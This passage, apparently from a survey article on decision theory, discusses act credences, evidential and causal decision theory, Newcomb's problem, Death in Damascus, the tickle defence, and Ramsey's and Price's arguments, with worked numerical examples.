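Spohn had already argued, without appealing to bets, that "probabilities of acts play no role in decision making". An agent chooses the option she likes best, however probable it is, so he saw no point in attributing such probabilities to her.

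Rabinowicz has several answers to the objection that such credences are useless. Yesterday the agent may have had good evidence that she would probably choose A today, and she still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate. Even if her credence is useless, it may do no harm, and then it is unclear why she should drop it. It may also be useful. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can save time by not considering it in detail.

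He also mentions a well-known case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death in Damascus. Death is waiting in one of two towns, having predicted which one the agent will go to, and she wants to be in the other. Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever town people choose, and that surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. Let q be her act credence for the first town. Her credence that Death is there is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Under CDT,

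U(first town) = 0.9 − 0.8q

U(second town) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

If q is 0.8, these come to 0.26 and 0.74, so she should prefer the second town. But as she becomes more inclined to go there, q falls, and once it is below 0.5 the first town looks better. Her act credences help to explain why she keeps changing her mind. Spohn told Rabinowicz that examples like this use decision theory to describe how people deliberate, which he thinks it isn't suited to do.

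Joyce goes further than Rabinowicz and claims that an account of free agency needs act credences. Liu and Price set out his argument in detail. Joyce first grants much of what worries Levi, including that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is a fallacy and that act credences don't justify any choice. In his view they help explain how a choice comes about. An agent who regards an act as under her control believes that she will do it if she decides to and won't if she decides not to. Joyce expresses this with conditional credences of 1 in the act given the decision to do it, and in not doing it given the decision not to. If she also has unconditional credences about her decisions, she must have unconditional credences about her acts.

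Joyce's main reason for saying that someone deliberating should have credences about her own decisions is his view that decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs. If the options seem equally good at first, she is equally confident that she will decide on each. When she realises that one of them is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and she finishes deliberating when she is certain. On this account, these credences change throughout her deliberation, and she could not deliberate without them.

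Liu and Price reply that a deliberator can have conditional credences about what would follow from a decision without having a credence about which decision she will make. The argument that she must have such a credence then depends on the theory that decisions are beliefs. Anyone who agrees with Fernandes that we can't form beliefs by deciding has no reason yet to accept that act credences are compulsory, though they may still be permissible.

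### Gaps in an agent's credences

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues that someone deliberating may have probabilities for her own options, and that the arguments to the contrary fail. He sorts these arguments into four groups, based on agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory. The last three concern the issues that Spohn and Levi disputed. According to the agency arguments, an agent who predicts her own choice treats herself as something other than an agent. Hájek replies that a bookmaker who gives odds on what she will do does not disrespect her agency, so it is unclear why she would disrespect it by taking the same view of herself.

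He also objects that the crowding-out thesis creates credence gaps, which are propositions that a rational agent can't assign any credence to. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several of his examples. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 that she will order red wine this evening, lose that credence when she looks at the menu, and have a new one once she has ordered. Bayesians usually say that credences should change only in response to new evidence, but looking at the menu needn't have told her anything about herself. The thesis also creates gaps for propositions about other people. Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry.

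In another of Hájek's cases, a person studies an unnamed agent's situation and forms credences about what the agent will choose. She then learns that she is the agent. It would be odd if learning this made her credences disappear. If anything, she should now be better informed than an onlooker, since she has access to her own inclinations.

Liu and Price think that such gaps in credence are ordinary. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident now, but she hasn't settled on another figure. If she thinks that a guilty butler will kill again, she has no settled credence that there will be another murder either. Real people take time to revise their beliefs, and Liu and Price think that someone who is deliberating is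 revising a belief about what she will do.

The comparison answers the objection that credence gaps are strange in themselves. It works less well against the objection about evidence, because Marple stopped relying on her old figure because of something she had learned, while the woman with the menu may have learned nothing. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference but need a further argument to explain it.

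### Transparency and the word "credence"

Their explanation comes from the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks me whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I try to remember my state of mind. If they ask whether I believe it is raining now, I look out of the window. I answer the question about my belief by answering one about the weather, which philosophers call transparency. Moran thinks the same is true of action. Someone asked what she is about to do normally answers by considering what she has most reason to do, not by collecting evidence about herself.

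Someone deliberating can find out about her own mind in two ways. The theoretical way is to use evidence, as an onlooker would, and the deliberative way is to make up her mind. Liu and Price claim that the deliberative way displaces the theoretical one while she is using it, and they take this to be the true part of the crowding-out thesis. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. He can answer with a decision and a prediction. If her second question is instead whether he expects to have toast today, it seems only to repeat the first.

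They also think that much of the dispute is about words. Suppose the guest's phone predicts his breakfasts from his past orders. If we count the guest and his phone as a single agent, that agent has a credence about the toast while he deliberates. If an agent is whatever takes responsibility for the decision, the phone is not part of him. Or suppose he remembers being 70% confident last night that he would order toast. We could call this a credence he still has, or a record of one he has stopped using. In their paper on Ramsey and Joyce, they say the same about Joyce's partly formed decisions, which Joyce calls beliefs and Ramsey would have called intentions. Neither philosopher thinks that earlier evidence dictates them, a point that Joyce develops into his thesis of evidential autonomy.

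This diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Rabinowicz and Hájek ask why an agent who had good evidence about her choice a minute ago can't go on believing what that evidence supports. Transparency shows that she doesn't normally consult the evidence when making up her mind, but it takes a further argument to show that she no longer holds the belief.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) denies that someone must put aside a prediction of her own choice, even a certain one, while she decides. Hieronymi accepts that predicting and deciding are different, because they answer different questions and rely on different reasons. No amount of evidence that someone will go for a walk amounts to her deciding to go. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a person's best friend is sure that she will adopt a child, and she trusts her friend enough to be sure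 of it too. She hasn't yet decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction should grow.

Hieronymi argues that someone deliberating can treat the future as both certain and open, because it has to be open only in the sense that it depends on her decision, and she can be certain what she will decide. The future can also be uncertain without being open in this sense, as when a person has a 30% chance of developing a disease whatever she does.

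Hieronymi doesn't discuss Spohn or Levi, but if she is right, even the weak thesis is false. The fourth step of Levi's argument would fail, because an agent could be certain that she will choose the better option and still have the worse one available. Principles of rational choice would then have an option to exclude. But EDT would face a difficulty, because the ratio definition leaves credences conditional on an option undefined when the agent is certain she won't take it.

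Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a position between Hájek and Levi, arguing that deliberation "complicates" prediction without ruling it out. Her main example, borrowed from Berislav Marušić, is someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner is committed but can take part only if she wins a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each. But sticking to the training is up to the first runner, unlike the result of a lottery. Vavova thinks the first runner would be mistaken to treat her record like lottery odds. The record is still relevant, since it is evidence that training will be hard and that she may need help.

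Vavova's examples concern whether someone will persevere for months, so they don't bear directly on the strong thesis. Levi allows credences about later choices, and so did Ramsey, who thought that a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a factual question by standing back from her future self. The examples do show that a probability can be relevant to a decision in more than one way, and that an agent needn't choose between using it as a bookmaker would and ignoring it.

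### Evidence without act credences

These arguments concern only act credences, P(A), so they do not by themselves make correlational evidence irrelevant. To show that it is irrelevant, we would also have to assume that P(K|A) exists only if P(A) does.

Ramsey wrote in 1929 that when we deliberate, we often judge that q would probably result if we did p. Liu and Price quote his remark that we can have this degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". Whether to do p is a practical matter for the agent, who can make p true or false, and not something she is trying to discover. Ramsey therefore treated conditional credence as primitive, meaning that we can understand it without first having the unconditional credences in the ratio that usually defines it. Price, D. H. Mellor and Hájek have since defended the same view. Hájek also thinks we can have credences about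 our own acts, but he argues for that separately.

A bet that is called off in some circumstances illustrates what a primitive conditional credence could be. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the million is in the opaque box, but the seller refunds its price if the agent takes both boxes. An agent who trusts the predictor should regard $99 as a fair price. This expresses a credence of 0.99 in the million given that she takes one box, and we didn't need to ask how likely she is to take one box. At that price, the ticket has no expected gain or loss if she takes one box, so it gives her no reason to take one box.

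The ratio still serves as a test of consistency. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's credences may have gaps, provided that we could fill them in so that every conditional credence equals the appropriate ratio. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.99 that the million is there if she takes one box, and 0.01 if she takes two. She passes the test, because we could give her any credence between 0 and 1 for taking one box without contradicting those conditional credences. EDT can therefore still rank her options, and according to Rabinowicz, Spohn himself suggested this way of rescuing the theory.

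She has to be careful about what else she believes, however. Suppose 1,000 people have faced the boxes, and the predictor was right about 99% of those who chose each option:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 99 | 1 |
| Took both boxes | 9 | 891 |

The rows of the table give a probability of 0.99 for the million if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. The columns show that 99 of the 108 people whose box held the million took one box, as did one of the 892 whose box was empty. If the agent applies both sets of figures to herself, her credence that she will take one box must be 0.1, the proportion of people who did. Rabinowicz shows that, in general, credences in the background states given the options, together with credences in the options given the states, determine the act credences. EDT needs only the row figures, so an agent who accepts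 the strong thesis can use those and decline to apply the column figures to herself.

### Levi's charge against causal decision theory

CDT has a harder time without act credences, because the credence in the million that it uses depends on them, as in Gallow's calculation:

P(million) = P(million|one box) × P(one box) + P(million|two boxes) × P(two boxes).

If her conditional credences are 0.99 and 0.01, we can rearrange this to get

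P(one box) = (P(million) − 0.01) / 0.98.

If her credence in the million is 0.5, she is committed to a credence of 0.5 that she will take one box, and if it is 0.9, she is committed to about 0.91. She can't have a definite credence in the million without having one in her options. Rabinowicz gives the general formula and notes that Spohn and Levi both accept that the strong thesis applies to every event the agent takes to be correlated with her present options. The worried wife was one example, and the contents of the opaque box are another.

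The one exception is when her credence in the million is the same given either option. The act credences then cancel out, so she can have that credence without having any view about what she will do. But in that case the million is evidentially independent of her choice, and CDT and EDT agree.

Levi uses this connection to argue that CDT has no distinct subject matter. His version of Newcomb's problem specifies how likely the agent is to take one box given each prediction, say 0.99 if the predictor foresaw one box and 0.01 if he foresaw two. To find her credence in the million given that she takes one box, she must combine these probabilities with an unconditional credence in the million. If that is 0.5, the result is 0.99, but if it is 0.01, the result is only 0.5. She can't supply the unconditional credence without committing herself to act credences. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem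 isn't a proper decision problem, and that it can't be used to show that CDT differs from other theories.

He thinks two kinds of theory survive. In Leonard Savage's kind, the agent has credences for states of the world, which are independent of her acts, but none for the acts themselves. The other kind evaluates options by the conditional credences of their consequences. Jeffrey's original theory does not survive, because it gives a credence to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent will do. This difference also matters for attempts to derive an agent's credences from her preferences. A theorem like Savage's yields credences only for states. If people do have credences for their acts, the theorem leaves out some of their beliefs, so having a credence can't simply consist in having the preferences from which such a theorem derives it.

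Levi's objection to Newcomb's problem has less force if we say that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who choose each option. This directly states the credences given the options, so we don't need to convert anything. A theory of the second kind that Levi allows will then recommend taking one box. So the crowding-out thesis can remove the weights that CDT uses while leaving EDT's in place, even though it might have seemed to free the agent from the evidence her choice provides.

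A causal decision theorist could reply that she doesn't need a credence about whether the million is in the box, since taking both boxes is better whether or not it is. Likewise, in the lesion case, smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion. But in Death in Damascus, which town is better depends on where Death is, so CDT can't compare them until the agent has a credence about where he is waiting. Given Death's record of predicting where people will go, she can have that credence only if she has credences about which town she will choose.

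Joyce accepts that his theory requires agents to predict their own acts, so he defends act credences against Levi. If he is right that a rational agent has them, CDT has the input it needs. He adds that we avoid the fallacy of "I am likely to do this, so I should" as long as we don't use an act's probability to calculate any act's expected utility. CDT's formula meets this condition in one sense, since it contains the probabilities of background states, P(K), and not those of acts, P(A). But P(K) depends on P(A) whenever the options are correlated with the background states. In Newcomb's problem this dependence never affects which option CDT favors, but in Damascus, CDT's recommendation reverses if the agent's credence that she will choose the first town rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

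## When a choice is explained by beliefs and desires the agent knows she has

A deliberating agent's choice can be evidence about the past whether or not she has credences about what she will do, so EDT still seems to forbid smoking when it is a sign of the lesion. Ellery Eells, who defended EDT in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), thought the theory does not imply this. A smoker who has noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, and Eells extended this point to any common cause that affects a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires.

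*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes the thought experiment that gave the "tickle defence" its name. An agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Real agents don't have such tickles, but Eells thought that a reflective agent always has a substitute, a true description of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle".

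### The lesion with an urge in between

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 90% feel an urge to smoke, as do 10% of people without the lesion. Among people with the urge, 80% smoke, and among people without it, 10% do. These last two figures are the same whether or not a person has the lesion. Smoking itself is harmless, but 50% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, we would expect to find:

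| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Urge and lesion | 144 | 36 |
| Urge but no lesion | 64 | 16 |
| Lesion but no urge | 2 | 18 |
| Neither | 72 | 648 |

Of the 282 smokers, 146 (about 52%) have the lesion, so a smoker's risk of cancer is about 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.05, or 28%. Only 54 of the 718 abstainers have the lesion, so an abstainer's risk is about 8%. If smoking is worth 1 to the agent, cancer costs her 100, and these figures are her only evidence, EDT gives smoking a value of about −27 and abstaining a value of about −8, so it recommends abstaining.

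Once she notices that she has the urge, she knows she is in the top two rows. Of the 208 smokers in those rows, 144 have the lesion, as do 36 of the 52 abstainers. Both proportions are about 69%, so her risk of cancer is about 36% whether she smokes or not. Smoking is now worth about −35 and abstaining about −36, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT did all along.

The urge screens off smoking from the lesion, meaning that the two are no longer correlated once we know whether a person has the urge. Learning that she has the urge is bad news for the agent, since the risk for the whole population is only 14%, but she can't undo the bad news by abstaining.

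### What the defence assumes

Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning in general form in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let A be smoking, C the lesion, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The lesion affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C).
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are, so P(T) = 1.
3. Therefore P(A|C) = P(A|not C).
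4. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so P(C|A) = P(C|not A).
5. Since smoking is connected with cancer only through the lesion, smoking isn't evidence of cancer either.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT who favours taking one box, gives a similar argument in section 4.3 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). One of his premises, Mental Causation, is the claim in step 1. The other, Transparency, is slightly weaker than step 2, since it requires only that the agent know enough about her beliefs and desires for her choice to reveal nothing more about them. Ahmed uses the argument to show that realistic medical cases are not counterexamples to EDT. Eells hoped to show this and also that followers of EDT should take both boxes.

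Mental Causation is plausible for a lesion that produces a craving. But a lesion could instead affect how people reason, making them more receptive to arguments for CDT without changing their desires. Two people who enjoy smoking equally would then make different choices, and being persuaded to smoke would be evidence of the lesion. Eells assumes that the agent doesn't believe anything like this. As Khan explains, Eells supposes the agent thinks that whatever made her rational, such as her training or her genes, influences how she evaluates her options far more than the common cause does.

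That is reasonable to believe about most lesions, but harder to believe about Newcomb's predictor. Nearly everyone who faces the boxes wants money and has been told the same things about him. People who take one box differ from people who take both mostly in their view of which choice is rational, so a predictor who is right 99% of the time must be responding to that view. The agent could count this view among her beliefs, but she may not know which argument will convince her until she has finished thinking about the problem. By then she has already done the calculation she needed the information for.

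When the stakes are high, EDT recommends smoking only if transparency holds almost perfectly. If the agent is only 90% sure from introspection that she has the urge, supposing she smokes raises her confidence to about 99%, and supposing she abstains lowers it to about 67%. Her risk of cancer is then 36% if she smokes and 26% if she abstains, so EDT again recommends abstaining. With these payoffs, she has to be about 99.2% sure of the urge before EDT recommends smoking.

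David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted that fully rational agents who know their own minds never face a Newcomb problem. But he objected to the defence because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person might be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong those are until she acts.

Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since people must weigh all the relevant causal relationships to use it. He thinks we should compare the two theories by how each would guide an agent who is able to use it, and that nobody can calculate with beliefs and desires she has no access to. This is a fair point about what it takes to apply a theory, but an agent can use a desire in a calculation without having an accurate belief about it. Her enjoyment of smoking could affect u(A,K) while she remains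 unsure whether she enjoys it more than other people do, and this uncertainty is what makes her choice informative.

### Options she is sure she won't take

Complete self-knowledge creates a different difficulty. On Eells's account, the lesion leads a rational person to smoke by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option. If she knows these beliefs and desires, knows that she is rational, and can work out what follows, she will be certain that she will smoke. Her credence that she will abstain is then 0, so P(lesion|abstain) is undefined on the ratio definition. EDT needs this conditional probability to compare the two options, and the defence was supposed to show that it equals P(lesion|smoke).

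In the worked example, one in five people with the urge abstain. Something must explain why they don't give in, and the example avoided the difficulty by stipulating that the explanation has nothing to do with the lesion. A small change to that stipulation reverses the result. Suppose that, among people with the urge, 81% of those with the lesion smoke and 79% of those without it do. The cancer risk for people with the urge is then 36.4% if they smoke and 35.2% if they abstain. With a disutility of 100 for cancer, the difference outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so EDT recommends abstaining, even if nothing determines who gives in.

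The tickle defence therefore works only if the agent's knowledge of herself leaves some chance that she will do something else, and she believes that this chance is unconnected with the background state.

A predictor could upset the balance. Imagine one predictor who forecasts what people decide to do, and another who forecasts what they finally do, including the rare cases where someone decides on both boxes and then takes only one. Each is right 99% of the time about whatever he forecasts, even among people who don't follow through. An agent knows that she has decided to take both boxes but thinks there is a small chance that she won't carry out her decision. EDT gives her these values:

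| What he forecasts | P(million\|one box) | P(million\|two boxes) | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Final acts | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Once the agent knows what she has decided, her act gives her no further evidence about a forecast of that decision. But her act is still evidence about a forecast that takes into account lapses, in which she fails to act as she decided. Under EDT she should therefore take one box, even though she has decided to take both.

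Jeffrey met this difficulty when he tried to revise EDT. His rule was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". An option is "ratifiable" if no alternative has a higher V when the agent supposes that she has finally decided on that option. Sobel (1986) explains in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that this rule favours confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each prisoner thinks that, once she has decided, whether she carries out her decision is irrelevant to what the other will do.

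The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing, after she had decided to, would probably stop the other too. In this variant, only staying silent is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought the prisoners should confess, and he conceded that his rule didn't work in every case. Sobel finds the variant far-fetched, since a stroke or a truth drug would be unlikely to affect both prisoners in the same way, but he agrees that a possible case is enough to refute the rule. The predictor who forecasts final acts is a less far-fetched example, because in Newcomb's story his forecasts already match what people do.

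An agent who gives an option a credence of 0 can still get a number for EDT to use. She could treat conditional credences as primitive, as Ramsey did, or take the value that P(K|A) approaches as her credence in A approaches 0, as Huttegger does. But neither method determines what the number should be. However rare lapses become, her credence in the million given a lapse stays at 0.01 with one predictor and 0.99 with the other.

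The same difficulty arises for an agent that decides by proving things about its own decision procedure. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what it will get if it takes each amount, and acts on the first set of answers it finds. If it first proved the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing," it would take $5. The part about $10 would then be true, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is true in standard logic. The program can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the program may take $5 for no good reason. The underlying problem, according to a comment on the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points*, is that if someone can deduce exactly what a program does, then supposing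 that it does something else produces a contradiction, from which anything follows. One remedy is to have the program immediately take any option it proves it won't take. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof, so all its options stay open. But this rule also prevents it from working out what it will do, so its act may remain evidence about what someone else predicted, and the tickle defence can't remove that evidence.

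### Deliberation as a process

In his original argument, Eells doesn't explain how an agent comes to know the beliefs and desires she will finally act on. Jeffrey thought she would know them by the end of her deliberation. In the 1980s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms built a mathematical model to find out whether deliberation would give her this knowledge.

In his model, an agent's act credences change as she thinks. She calculates V for each option and becomes more confident that she will take the one with the higher V. Her new act credences are evidence about the million, so she recalculates V and adjusts them again. If b is her act credence for taking both boxes, b rises when V(two boxes) is higher than V(one box), falls when it is lower, and stays the same when the two are equal.

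If P(million|one box) stays at 0.99 and P(million|two boxes) stays at 0.01, b, her credence that she will take both boxes, falls towards 0 and she takes one box. Eells and Jeffrey expected these conditional credences to change, because the more she learns about her own attitudes, the less evidence her choice can add. Skyrms represented this idea by making the gap between the two credences shrink to zero as b approaches 0 or 1, when she is nearly sure what she will do.

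Suppose the gap equals 4b(1 − b), which is 1 when b is 0.5 and 0 when b is 0 or 1. With the usual prizes, taking one box has the higher V when the gap is more than 0.001, so an agent who starts out undecided moves towards one box. She stops when b has fallen to about 0.00025, because the gap is then 0.001 and the two options have the same V. She is now 99.975% sure that she will take one box, but if she became any surer, taking both would look better and she would move back. In Skyrms's words, she still has "nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.975% sure that she will.

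In 1984, Eells answered with a model in which agents feel an urgency to act and so avoid getting stuck. He argued that they would take both boxes. Huttegger objects that an agent's preferences don't determine whether she hurries or procrastinates, so the model adds an assumption to EDT and doesn't show what EDT itself recommends. He also doubts that urgency would necessarily lead her to take both boxes.

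Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for b but changes the assumption about the gap. In his model, the two conditional credences move towards each other as deliberation continues, however sure or unsure the agent is about what she will do. If they become equal, they stay equal. For example, suppose the gap halves after each round of thought and the two credences always add up to 1:

| Rounds | P(million\|one box) | P(million\|two boxes) | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
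|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 0.5153 | 0.4847 | $515,313 | $485,688 |
| 10 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,479 | $500,521 |

For nine rounds, she grows more confident that she will take one box. After the tenth, taking both boxes has the higher value, and b begins to rise. The options are equally good at one moment, but she doesn't stay there, because she is still learning about her attitudes and the gap is still closing.

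Huttegger shows that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose an agent's b follows Skyrms's rule, her conditional credences converge until they are equal, everything changes smoothly, and nothing else affects her deliberation. Then if b starts anywhere strictly between 0 and 1, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. So EDT and CDT agree about Newcomb's problem under these conditions. The credences don't have to become equal, as long as the gap between them narrows enough for her to switch to favoring both boxes.

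The result depends mostly on the assumption that the credences converge. Once they are equal, her choice is evidentially independent of the million, and the two rules agree however the independence arose. The model answers Skyrms by showing that an agent can reach this point without getting stuck, though it doesn't show that deliberation will take her there.

Huttegger says that the gap will stop closing at some point if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could discover by reflection. If the gap is still above 0.001 then, she may end up taking one box. He expects convergence when an agent acts with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities, and a decision rule that she regards as correct. An agent who thinks that hidden factors also influence her is partly an observer of her own behaviour, which Huttegger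 regards as a special and uncomfortable position. Huw Price developed a remark of Ramsey's into the view that our present choices are never evidence about the past from our own perspective. Huttegger presents his result as more modest than this view.

Integrity rules out hidden influences on the agent, but it doesn't obviously rule out a predictor who reasons faster than she does. He might know her credences, utilities and decision rule, and work out what she will choose before she does. Until she works it out too, her choice can still be evidence of his prediction. Once she has, she is certain what she will do, so her other options have a credence of 0 and we again face the problem of conditioning on them.

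Her final beliefs can also be odd. In the example above, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes but has a credence of 0.5 that the million is there, although the predictor is right about 99% of people who take both. Huttegger regards the 0.5 as an artefact of making the two conditional credences add up to 1. If they can vary separately, we can assume that an agent who becomes sure of taking both boxes also becomes sure that the opaque box is empty. This fits the predictor's record much better, but it is an additional assumption about how she deliberates.

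### Cases where no option dominates

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, so once independence holds, the agent's final credence that the million is there doesn't affect what she should do. Sobel argues that Eells's defence fails in cases where no option is better whatever the state, even if deliberation always ends in independence.

In his Popcorn Problem, someone at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. She also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too quickly for her to notice consciously, when and only when there is some for sale. She is so suggestible that she expects to go to the counter only if the signal influences her. Her going to the counter would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn.

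Sobel doesn't give exact figures, but suppose her credence that there is popcorn is 0.05 overall and 0.9 given that she goes. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't. Staying in her seat is worth −1 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. EDT gives going a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and staying a value close to 0. CDT gives going a value of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9 and staying a value of −0.05.

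If she follows EDT, she becomes more confident that she will go, which makes her more confident that there is popcorn. If her deliberation ends as Eells says it should, her choice no longer provides evidence. Her credence in popcorn is then about 0.9 whether she goes or stays, and both rules favour going. If she had followed CDT from the start, she would have become more confident that she would stay and that the popcorn had sold out, and both rules would favour staying. The rules agree in each final state, but they lead agents who start with the same evidence to different ones. Sobel thinks she should plainly stay, since she was nearly sure that there was nothing to buy. His later *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) allows that Newcomb problems may be impossible for ideal agents who attend to their metatickles, but maintains that the two rules still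 disagree in some cases without a dominant option.

Khan applies Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent is already in Damascus and would pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo:

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 10 | 0 |
| She flees | −1 | 9 |

Let x be the agent's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y her credence that he is there given that she flees. EDT gives staying a value of 10x and fleeing a value of 9(1 − y) − y, or 9 − 10y, so it recommends staying when x + y is more than 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation depends on the difference between two conditional credences, which convergence removes. The recommendation in Khan's case depends instead on the sum x + y, which convergence might not change.

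Khan thinks the credences most plausibly converge by each moving the same distance towards their average. If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99, and both move to 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so the agent becomes certain that she will stay. If x and y had initially added up to less than 0.9, she would have become certain that she would flee.

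A follower of CDT who deliberates in Skyrms's way reaches neither result. Her credences stop changing when the two options have equal expected utility, which happens when her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. (Khan puts her act credence for fleeing at 0.474 at this point, but the payoffs in the table and a reliability of 99% give 0.449.) An agent using Huttegger's model would generally finish with the same act credence only if her conditional credences converged along a different path, and at exactly the right speed relative to the changes in her act credences. Khan considers this too contrived to count as a reconciliation of the two theories.

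The path Khan prefers also leaves the agent with strange beliefs. She is certain that she will stay in Damascus and knows that Death almost always predicts correctly, yet she thinks he is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. If x and y both fell to 0.01 to match his record, her choice would still be evidentially independent of where he is. But fleeing would be worth 8.9 and staying 0.1, so she would start to change her mind again.

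## The argument that a deliberating agent's choice is independent of the past

The tickle defence works only for agents who know enough about their own beliefs and desires. Frank Ramsey claimed in 1929 that while a person is making a choice, that choice can't be evidence about the past for her. If he was right, this self-knowledge is unnecessary.

### Ramsey's "ultimate contingency"

In *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey mainly tries to explain what laws of nature are. He takes a law to be a rule for judging, such as "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". He also asks what we believe about the future that we don't believe about the past.

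In *The practical arrow*, Price quotes Ramsey's answer at length. Ramsey called it plainly untrue that nothing in the present affects how probable any past event is for us, which is one thing we might mean by saying that the past is settled. A wet pavement, for instance, makes it more probable that it rained. But he accepted the narrower claim that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat my choice as a sign of the past, and so can I later, but while I am choosing, it affects only the probability of the future for me. In a sense, he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

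Ramsey's claim is evidential independence, restricted to past events and to the moment of choice. It allows an agent and an onlooker to disagree about what her choice indicates without either being mistaken. In Nozick's example, the son's friends may treat his going to graduate school as a sign that he has the gene, and he may see it that way himself a year later. The claim also allows an agent to treat the million as uncorrelated with her choice while she decides, and as correlated again as soon as she has chosen. Ramsey's remark doesn't explain why the correlation should disappear and then return, but later writers have tried to.

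Ramsey also thought that the difference between cause and effect comes from deliberation. If two things are correlated, each is evidence for the other, and someone who only wants to know what the world is like needn't care which is the cause. But someone deciding what to do has to reason forwards in time, from each option to what would follow from it.

Price develops this idea with an example. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. An onlooker who sees a woman choose one has some evidence that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. If we raise a child in Berlin, we can expect the craving later, but if we produce the craving in an adult, we have no reason to expect that the adult grew up in Berlin. The correlation holds only when we control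 the childhood, so the childhood causes the craving and not the reverse. In 1993, Price and Peter Menzies proposed understanding causation in general through such "agent probabilities", meaning probabilities as an agent would assess them.

The experimenter produces a craving in a way that has nothing to do with where the subject grew up. But if the woman chooses a doughnut because she craves one, she is acting on a desire that may well come from her childhood. Price therefore has to show that her choice breaks the correlation as the experimenter's intervention does.

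### Price's argument

Price (2011) tries to show this in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. We can set out his argument in five steps.

1. While an agent deliberates, no earlier fact that she could know about before deciding is evidence, for her, about which option she will take.
2. Evidence is symmetrical, so supposing that she takes an option gives her no evidence about any such fact.
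3. Her credences given each option should therefore be the same as if a random device were choosing for her.
4. Causal beliefs are beliefs about these credences. An outcome depends causally on an act if an expert in the agent's position would change her credence in the outcome on supposing that she does the act.
5. EDT, used with these credences, therefore gives the same advice as CDT.

The third step provides a test, which can be applied to the earlier population. Half of those people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without. If a random device assigned 500 people to smoke and 500 to abstain, we would expect 250 people in each group to have the lesion. An agent who used these figures would have a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, whether she supposed that she would smoke or abstain. On the earlier payoffs, EDT would value smoking at 1 − 50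 = −49 and abstaining at −50, so it would recommend smoking. Price concludes that someone who abstains to avoid bad news has made "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision", because she followed the right rule but used an onlooker's credences.

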